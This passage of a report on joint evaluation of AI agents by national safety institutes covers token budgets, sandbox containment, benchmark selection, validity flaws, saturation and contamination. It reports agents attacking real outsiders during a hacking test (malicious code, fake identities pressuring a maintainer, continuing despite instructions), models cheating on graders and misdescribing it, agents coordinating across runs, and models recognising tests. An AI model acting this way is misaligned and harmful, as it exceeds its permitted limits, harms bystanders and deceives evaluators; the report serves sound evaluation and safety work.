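The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it seems to extend beyond the tasks in AISI's hacking suite, the longest of which AISI lists as 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget can hardly raise the scores of models like these, so the tester needs harder tasks.

A larger token budget doesn't help on every task, either. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software-engineering benchmarks by about 25%, but every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. The institute can't say exactly how much of the gain on hacking tasks came from the models and how much from its scaffold, which summarised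 earlier steps to keep long runs going.

Even so, a score without a budget is incomplete. UK AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows the score at different budgets, since a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. This need not require a separate test for each budget. An evaluator can run the agent once with a high limit and note how many tokens it had used when it solved each task. (If the agent knows its limit, it may pace itself, and then the evaluator does need separate runs.)

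High token limits are less expensive than they might seem. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, at early 2026 prices. A benchmark of a hundred tasks, run five times each, would cost about $5,000 per model. Smaller institutes may struggle to pay this for every model, and some newer tests need far more tokens, but institutes could share the cost by agreeing which of them runs the tests with the largest budgets.

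Irregular has proposed another useful measure, the cost per success. If ten attempts at $12 each produce three successes, each success costs $40. This figure tends to fall at first as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that would fail anyway. The cost per success of a hacking agent also gives some idea of who could afford to use it.

### Containment is part of the specification

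Evaluators also have to decide what an agent can reach outside the test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents a hacking challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It tested seven models on two such networks, in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* disclosed in August that agents took action against real people or organisations on the internet in ten of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

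In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases almost the only thing that prevented it was human vigilance.

The agents had not broken out of their sandbox; UK AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. This was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had also turned off the developers' hacking filters to measure the agents' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. The activity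 began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic.

The incident also made the test a worse measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Their runs were not independent, so they could not count as repetitions of the same test.

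Clearer instructions would probably have made the attack less likely, but would not have ruled it out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the notes that the agent worked from. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 runs out of 25, so an institute could not rely on such an instruction alone.

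The problem affects more than one model. In a further test of eight models on 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models behave better or are just better at recognising a test.

The main argument against sealing every agent in a simulation is that a model that thinks nothing is real may act differently when something is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. But the loss of realism doesn't justify exposing people to an agent when they never agreed to take part. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It tightened internet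 controls, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests before resuming most of the work around the start of October, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

Evaluators also have to check that their barriers work. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

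In the United States, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since published advice on incidents like these. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating what it calls "super intelligence" agents, although its definition fits an ordinary agent made of a model and a scaffold. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent breaks its operator's explicit or implicit limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

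The word "implicitly" matters because UK AISI had never told its agents not to attack outsiders. The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker caused. If the booking agent forwards an inbox because of an instruction hidden in an email, that would be a security failure but not a control incident. Institutes that want to compare how often incidents happen will have to count them the same way.

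Anthropic said after the July incident that evaluators needed a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. The Network would be a natural place to have it. The sandbox clause in the draft text above says that an agent must not be able to affect real people, but doesn't say how an evaluator should ensure this. Drawing on the British and American documents, a joint protocol could add these requirements:

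- The agent has no internet access unless the evaluator justifies it in writing. Where it needs access, it can reach only a short list of approved addresses, through a connection that the evaluator monitors.

- Before the first scored run, someone tries to reach the outside world from inside the sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the intended route to a solution works.

- Every institute gives the agent the same written statement of what the task includes and what is off limits, since the wording can change the agent's behaviour and its score.

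- Each run starts in a fresh environment, and agents can't leave messages for one another.

- A monitor watches the runs as they happen and can stop them. The report states what would trigger a stop and how many runs the evaluator stopped.

- The evaluator reports incidents and near-misses to the developer, anyone affected, and the other institutes that use the same test.

The last requirement will need some negotiation. Under the American document, organisations should notify the government, but a test in Canada could affect a software maintainer in Kenya, so the protocol would have to specify which institute contacts that person and how quickly. It should also let institutes warn one another before an investigation is complete, because several of them may be running the same agent with the same settings that week.

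## Choosing an open benchmark as the common reference

Institutes that agree on how to set up an agent still have to choose its tasks, and this choice can change the result more than the settings do. In the cybersecurity part of the Network's 2025 exercise, institutes ran two openly released models on two open hacking benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. The better model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the benchmark affected the success rate more than the model, the prompt or the tools did. If one country had picked Intercode and another Cybench, they would have given their ministers very different results for the same agent.

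### The case for open benchmarks

The main argument for building shared standards on open benchmarks is that anyone can find mistakes in the benchmarks. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". The institutes found the error by reading the task and the transcripts, and concluded that it had caused four of the agent's ten attempts to fail. If Intercode's owner had kept its tasks secret, the institutes would have had to accept the score without checking the task.

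Outsiders can also rerun an open benchmark. *Cybench* (2024), Stanford CRFM's post launching the benchmark of that name, reports that Llama 3.1 405B solved three of 40 tasks, or 7.5%. Princeton HAL, an independent leaderboard for agents, tested a "Turbo" version of the model and got 0%. The difference could come from the scaffold, the model version or chance. The Princeton run cost $2.93, so outsiders can afford to run more tests to look for the cause.

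Cost matters most to smaller institutes. Building an agent benchmark from scratch takes a lot of skilled work, while an open one is free to download. Of the 158 tasks in the fraud and data-leak part of the 2025 exercise, the Network took 148 from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote the other ten. Kenya could therefore take part and add what it thought was missing without building the whole test.

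An open benchmark usually comes with published scores, so a new institute can check its set-up against them. Two free programs for running evaluations, Inspect from UK AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, make open benchmarks easier to run, and both come with many already installed. Singapore used Moonshot to run the fraud and data-leak tests for the whole group.

Inspect also has a companion collection of benchmarks, Inspect Evals, whose documentation is a good model for a shared reference. Its entry for *CyberGym*, a benchmark of real software flaws, gives the version of the test, the command that starts it, the number of tasks and a comparison with the original paper. It also notes that the agent's sandbox has no internet access. Another institute can repeat that run without asking anyone for details. The risk with such tools is that testers will choose whatever is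 already installed, even if it doesn't measure what they need.

### The case against

One of critics' two main worries about open benchmarks is that evaluators will measure what is easy to score instead of what matters. The Network's guidance warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to favour things a machine can grade. For example, a program can easily check whether a booking agent bought a ticket for the right day, but checking whether the agent explained the refund terms fairly is much harder, so a benchmark may leave that out.

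Official endorsement could make this worse, because developers would have a strong incentive to aim for high scores on a benchmark that ten governments recommend. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that benchmark scores steer research and investment, and that they become less informative once developers aim for them. They find a gap between scores and users' satisfaction in a simulation, though they acknowledge that its assumptions partly produce the gap.

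The other worry is that a few builders in a few countries decide what everyone measures. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 44 were only in English. The Network's exercise covered nine languages, but the institutes translated the tasks from English into the other eight. Some builders also have a commercial interest. OpenAI, for example, published SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and has reported its own models' scores on it.

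The worry about concentration is real, but it isn't a good argument against openness, because a secret benchmark from a British or American institute would be just as concentrated, and Kenya could not inspect it or add to it. The concern about easy scoring is harder to answer, because publishing the tasks makes it easier for developers to aim for them. Governments can limit the damage by using an open benchmark to check that their institutes get comparable results, and by not treating a high score as proof that an agent is safe.

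### A selection procedure

Until 2024 nobody had published a structured way to assess the quality of AI benchmarks. For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than twenty people, including policymakers, developers and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria for a benchmark's design, code, documentation and upkeep. Most of the 24 benchmarks they then scored did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

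BetterBench covers AI benchmarks in general, and the Network's steps for choosing a public benchmark are for language models. An institute choosing a benchmark for agents could combine the two as follows.

1. **Name the construct**, meaning the ability or behaviour to measure. "Travel skills" is too vague. "Books a trip that meets every condition in the traveller's request" is specific enough to show which benchmarks are irrelevant.

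2. **List the candidates.** Inspect and Moonshot are a good place to start, but recent papers may describe better ones. For each candidate, write down what its builders say it measures and how that relates to the construct.

3. **Read the tasks by hand.** Two people should each try to solve a random thirty or so. They will notice if a request has two reasonable answers or no possible flight.

4. **Test the scoring.** Give it a correct booking, which should pass, and several wrong ones, which should fail. Include an agent that does nothing at all.

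5. **Check the difficulty.** Run a weak, a middling and a strong model on a sample of tasks. If all three score close to zero or close to 100%, the benchmark can't tell them apart.

6. **Count the tasks.** Suppose two agents have true success rates of 60% and 50%. With n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.7 ÷ √n. With 40 tasks that is 11 percentage points, so only a gap of about 22 points would be clear at the usual 95% level. A gap of 10 points needs about 190 tasks. (Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because it removes some of the luck.)

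7. **Check the languages**, including those of the websites and emails the agent will read. If a translation is necessary, find out who can check it.

8. **Check the licence and the maintainer.** Inspect Evals' *Cybench* leaves out one of that benchmark's 40 tasks because of its GPL licence, which puts conditions on reuse. Somebody also has to accept corrections and number the versions, or each institute will end up fixing its own copy.

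Most of this is a few days' work. The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because the benchmark appears to work without it.

### When doing nothing scores 38%

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful checklist for agent benchmarks so far. Its contributors include staff from UK AISI and from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. The checklist separates two questions that are easy to confuse.

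*Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A booking test fails if the agent can open a file that lists the correct flights. It also fails if the imitation airline site is broken, since even an excellent agent can't book anything there. The checklist has ten checks for task validity. They include clearing the environment between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and supplying a program that solves every task, to prove that a solution exists.

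*Outcome validity* means that the scoring program reports success only when the agent has succeeded, and always when it has. If the program only looks for the word "confirmed", it will pass an agent that booked a ticket for the wrong day. The checks for outcome validity depend on the scoring method. If the program compares the final state of the airline's records with a correct one, it should accept every correct final state and also check records that should not have changed. Otherwise it will pass an agent that books the right flight but also cancels another customer's.

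A further thirteen checks cover reporting, such as whether the builders published human scores and the score of a trivial agent.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular open benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also used it to repair an eleventh, CVE-Bench. The table lists the main flaws they describe, some of which other researchers had found first.

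| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | In some tasks the right result is no change, so an agent that does nothing passes | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests change the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
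| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Live websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena, using websites | The scoring accepts some empty answers and ignores irrelevant extra text | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | The tests miss some incorrect repairs | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong |
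| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The scoring counts a command that appears in a log, even if it never ran | Scores 32.5 points too high before repair |

τ-bench is the closest of these to the booking agent. It includes requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should refuse them. But the scoring only checks that the booking is unchanged, so it can't distinguish an agent that knows the rules from one that has crashed. The agent that did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which got 35%.

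Zhu and colleagues document repairs to only one benchmark, CVE-Bench. They corrected how it scored the logged command and closed a shortcut that let agents reach a supposedly forbidden server, which lowered success rates by another 10%. The table describes the other benchmarks as they were in mid-2025, and their maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws since. An institute should therefore test the version it downloads, which for τ-bench means running an agent that does nothing.

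Benchmark builders have started to use the checklist themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark of research agents and reports that the benchmark lacks a score for human researchers. Such self-assessments are helpful, but builders are poorly placed to notice what they have overlooked. For a shared reference, an institute that had no part in building the benchmark should complete the checklist.

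### Saturation in late 2026

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still be useless for comparing the best agents if they all score close to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit, at 30% for example, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a better model may still score higher.

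A benchmark's saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between its best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

"Nearly half" is a loose estimate because it depends heavily on how the number of tasks is counted. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number when they calculated the error, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%. Counting 20 tasks gives an index of 0.84, which is "high" saturation. Counting all 400 gives 0.03, which is "low". When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count for their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking hardly changed.

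They also found that older and smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into the formula, but it also makes practical sense because a small test can't detect small differences.

For agents, the recent scores are clearer than the index:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best score | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (35 of 40 tasks) | Solves hacking puzzles | 100% | April 2026 |
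| WorkBench | Does office work, such as sending emails | 98% | June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs real software | 96–97% | Mid-2026 |
| CyberGym | Reproduces known flaws in real software | 83% | April 2026 |
| FrontierCS 2 | Does computer-science research and development | 58% | October 2026 |
| DynamicMCPBench | Uses online tools | 51% | July 2026 |

The top four rows show how quickly this happens. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of WorkBench's tasks in March 2024 and 98% in June 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified has almost no room left for improvement, though the best models still score only 43–64% on its harder successors.

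Newer benchmarks leave agents more room to improve. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) has 48 tasks, 16 of which no agent passed. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks, 31% of which no model solved. Part of the reason is stricter scoring, since an agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all three runs.

Saturated benchmarks can mislead governments as well as researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which helped hide how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks. Private tests can saturate too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models saturated UK AISI's own hacking suite.

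A saturated benchmark can still be worth running for its other measurements. WorkBench also counts harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person. These fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%, which is still about 13 of the 690 tasks. A ministry might care more about those mistakes than about completing the last 2% of tasks.

### Can Cybench still serve?

Cybench is a good benchmark to review in full because public institutes have already used it together. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran it in the 2025 exercise, using software from CAISI.

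Cybench measures how well an agent solves "capture the flag" puzzles, in which it has to break into a system or decode a file to find a secret piece of text. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level competitions and cover six areas, including cryptography and web security. The puzzles are a reasonable proxy for technical hacking skill but a weaker guide to real attacks, where there may be no way in and a defender may be watching.

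Zhu and colleagues assessed Cybench against the checklist and found that it passed all twelve applicable validity checks, including the one for a working solution to every task. It failed four of the thirteen reporting checks because it had no measures against contamination, no plan to update the tasks, no statistics on significance and no score for a trivial agent.

Anthropic found grading errors in its own Cybench results that had marked correct answers as wrong. The errors may come from Anthropic's version of the test rather than the original. Either way, institutes have to check the scoring in the copy they run.

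Cybench fails on difficulty because it is now too easy for the strongest models. When Stanford launched the benchmark in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without help. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks the company ran, in each of ten attempts. Even if the model had failed the five tasks that Anthropic left out, it would have scored 87.5%. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the strongest models.

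Cybench has only 40 tasks, and testers don't all use the same ones. Inspect Evals includes 39, and Anthropic ran 35. *CT0* (2026) describes runs on 33, of which GPT-5.5 solved 27 with up to three attempts at each. If a joint document only specified "run Cybench", institutes could choose among several different tests.

**Languages, licence and maintainer.** Language matters less in this benchmark than in one for booking agents, because much of what the agent reads here is code. The licence is a problem for only one task. Stanford's researchers published everything an institute needs to run the benchmark, but without a plan for adding new tasks, they can't make it harder again.

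One way to get more out of the existing tasks is to test agents on smaller steps within them. Cybench's builders divided the tasks into 171 such steps, and *CT0* gives the agent a single attempt at each, with a small budget. The strongest model it used for comparison scored 56.1%. This works well for tracking small models, but it doesn't show an institute the most a hacking agent can do, since the low budget is part of what keeps the scores down.

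Cybench can therefore no longer serve as the common reference for the strongest agents, but a new institute could still use it to check its testing set-up. The institute could run an openly available model that other testers have found to solve about half the tasks, and look for mistakes if it gets a very different score. The two models in the 2025 exercise are less suitable because they scored only 8.2% and 10.5%. A serious fault in the set-up might make them fail only two or three more tasks.

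CyberGym is the obvious replacement. It uses flaws from real software, and with 1,507 tasks, the standard error of a score of 83% is only about one percentage point. But scores on it are also approaching the maximum. When *CyberGym* (Wang, 2026) described the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of its tasks. Mythos Preview solved 83% in April 2026. The summary of hacking results in Anthropic's later report on Mythos 5.1 lists four other tests and neither of these two.

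A joint position that names a single benchmark could be out of date within a year. The Network would do better to agree on a selection procedure and attach a dated list of benchmarks, each with an exact version. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, and the Network could do the same for its list. It might drop a benchmark as a reference for the strongest agents once the top five agents' scores are within the margin of error of one another. Members have met about every four months since November 2024, which is often enough to keep the list current.

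## Keeping a public benchmark valid after release

A benchmark can stop measuring what its builders intended even while it is still hard for the best agents. An agent may have learned the answers in training, may find a shortcut during the test, or may recognise the test and behave differently. The usual proposal is to keep the tasks secret, which helps a lot with learned answers, somewhat with shortcuts and hardly at all with test recognition.

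### Answers learned in training

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its tasks or answers were in the model's training data. This is usually hard to prove, but Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found a direct way to show it. They gave each of four openly available base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and one benchmark question, and let it keep writing after it had answered.

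Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with the official solutions, and copied a typo ("examble"). DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. But it also misses questions that a model memorised and didn't reproduce, so ERNIE's score without memorisation could be below 68.6.

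Signs that a model has already seen a benchmark are subtler in agents. One task in the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. A hidden scoring program checks that each voice stays within a range that the instructions don't mention. When Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A tester who saw only the benchmark score might have attributed a pass to musical skill. While working normally, the model appeared to state hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

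SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, has the same problem on a larger scale. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specific lines of the repair or its tests on more than 18%. OpenAI, which published the benchmark, stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce some of the solutions or task details.

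Some developers remove tasks that a model may have memorised. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screens three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. This is better than ignoring memorisation, but two developers who flag different tasks will report scores on different sets of tasks.

### Passing by a shortcut

CAISI, the American institute, used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. In its late 2025 account of the search, NIST defines cheating, regardless of the model's intentions, as exploiting a difference between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, so that passing no longer shows the ability being tested.

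The account distinguishes "solution contamination" from "grader gaming". In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example on the internet. The term does not refer to contamination of training data. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without accomplishing the task's purpose, for example by disabling some of the checks.

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Runs that passed by cheating |
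|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases. A cheating rate of 0.3% barely affects a score, but a rate of 4.8% can change a ranking. If one agent solves 58% of the tasks without cheating, and another solves 55% honestly and gains five points from undetected cheating, the second agent ranks higher.

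Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. In AISI's hacking tests, every model checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Over 475 runs per model, the rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. People at AISI read transcripts to keep cheating out of its published scores, and as far as AISI knows, none got through.

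Asking the agent about its behaviour cannot replace this work. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

It isn't clear whether the problem gets worse as models improve. AISI found no such trend. But NIST's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks that no agent could solve honestly. The more capable models generally cheated more on these tasks. Both results may be right, because an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when it can't solve a task honestly.

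### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each one was to be a test. Four open models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, they rated the test as more test-like about four times in five. Guessing would be right half the time. On some benchmarks, three leading closed models gave the transcripts an average probability above 83% of being tests.

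A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of recognition may be higher. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

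It is still uncertain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the same kind of change had at most small effects on open models' answers.

The booking agent example suggests that scores for conduct need more caution than scores for ability. Knowing that it is being tested won't help the agent find a better flight, but it might leave private messages alone while it suspects that someone is watching. Keeping tasks secret doesn't solve this, because a task that no model has seen can still contain an obviously fake airline. Testers can make the simulation more realistic, or run the same task with and without the details that reveal the test and compare the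 agent's conduct.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Memorised answers and answers found online | Outsiders can't look for mistakes |
| Regular replacement | The same, until the new tasks spread | Skilled work, and a break in the series of scores |
| Tasks generated afresh | The same | Someone has to check every new set |
| Restricted internet access | Answers found online | Less realistic conditions, and possibly lower scores |

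The loss of outside inspection is serious because a benchmark can contain many faulty tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, had to be repaired or retired, or about two-thirds. Some of the faults became visible only as agents improved, so one inspection before release is not enough.

A replacement benchmark can soon need replacing too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, but by October the best systems could solve almost every task in the repaired version, and only a subset of hard tasks still separated them. An institute that changes benchmarks this often should run several models on both the old and the new one, or it won't know whether a change in scores came from the models or the tasks.

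Generating new tasks automatically is quicker. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three leading models by having them fill in missing parts of questions, which a model that had memorised the questions should do well. They succeeded much less often on freshly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. But those were exam-style questions. A new task for a booking agent also needs consistent flights, emails and scoring program, and a generator can get any of these wrong.

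Restricting internet access is easy, but evaluators must decide how much realism to give up. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the institute's new policy, under which its coding agents work entirely offline, while its hacking agents may install software and visit approved sites. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, blocked the site that hosted many benchmarks. Blocking access does not stop a model from using answers it has already memorised.

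CAISI learned only from reading other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. It also found that some of its own rules were unclear or too strict. One rule barred agents from looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. Rewriting such rules takes almost no effort. Evaluators can also add scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about, and search transcripts for cheating that those checks miss.

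### Reading a gap between public and secret scores

Suppose a benchmark has 200 public travel requests and 200 secret ones. A new agent completes 80% of the public requests and 60% of the secret ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is far too large to be luck. The obvious explanation is that the model trained on the public requests.

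But suppose three-quarters of the public requests are for direct flights, while three-quarters of the secret ones need a connection. An agent that has seen none of the requests in either set books 90% of direct flights and 50% of connecting ones correctly. Its public score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50, or 80%. Its secret score is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50, or 60%. These are the same scores as before, but without contamination.

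The best way to avoid this confusion is to write all 400 requests first and then divide them at random. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can run an older model whose training ended before the public requests came out. If the older model gets 50% on the public requests and 48% on the secret ones, the two sets are about equally hard, and the gap between the new agent's scores is suspicious. If it gets 50% and 30%, the secret requests are harder.

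This check needs a lot of tasks. In the suspicious case, the new agent's gap is 18 points larger than the older model's, but the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. The older model also has to be reasonably good, since a model that fails nearly everything will score about the same on both sets even if one is much harder.

For the MaxxBench benchmark, researchers made small changes to 89 existing coding tasks. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones. Memorisation may explain much of the drop, but some of the altered tasks may also be harder for a model that has seen neither version.

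Contamination can also raise scores more on hard tasks than on easy ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the ten best entries. Their scores fell by more than a fifth on tasks rated at one to four hours, and by less than a tenth on shorter ones. An evaluator should therefore compare public and secret scores separately for easy and hard tasks, because an overall average can hide a large effect on the hard ones.

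### What NIST and Scale keep private

In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on unreleased data. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST acts as a neutral host, according to its road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026).

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), with 641 trials; checking variants in human genomes, with 10,000; and spotting public-safety emergencies, with 3,000. In each, the model receives text and an image and replies in text, so none of them tests agents. The programme started with results from a single model, listed only as "Example Model 1".

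According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that is not classified. It publishes the test plans, the metrics, and the scores with their uncertainty, so readers can find out how NIST graded a model without seeing the data. The same approach could work for agents, but NIST would also have to protect the contents of the imitation websites and inboxes used in the tests, since these can reveal the answers.

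DualChem, which Scale released on 28 October 2026, has a further reason for secrecy. The answers to its 600 chemistry questions could serve either legitimate research or someone trying to cause harm. Scale developed it with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Government experts helped decide what the questions should cover.

Scale has published DualChem's results and described the subjects and how experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but it says it holds out the data. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. With help from a model, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry raised their scores from about 32% to 48%. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told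 FedScoop that holding out the data makes the results trustworthy because no model has seen the test before (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

But outsiders can't check whether the answer key is wrong on any of the 600 questions, so they have to rely on Scale's account of its reviews.

### How much to publish

The Canadian institute holds that evaluators should publish as much as possible and justify anything they withhold. In its post, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to disclose a test's aim and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also describes what to withhold and what to offer instead.

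For hazardous data, evaluators should explain how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with some made-up examples. DualChem roughly fits this advice. For jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, evaluators can send the details securely to the developer or to government institutes such as the Network's members. The public should get only a description too general for anyone to work out the prompts.

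The post also recommends keeping part of any test set private. The public and private scores can then be checked against each other, and at least one of them should be free of contamination. The post doesn't settle how much to hold back, but it argues that a small private part would offer little protection, because developers can use the public tasks to generate similar ones for training.

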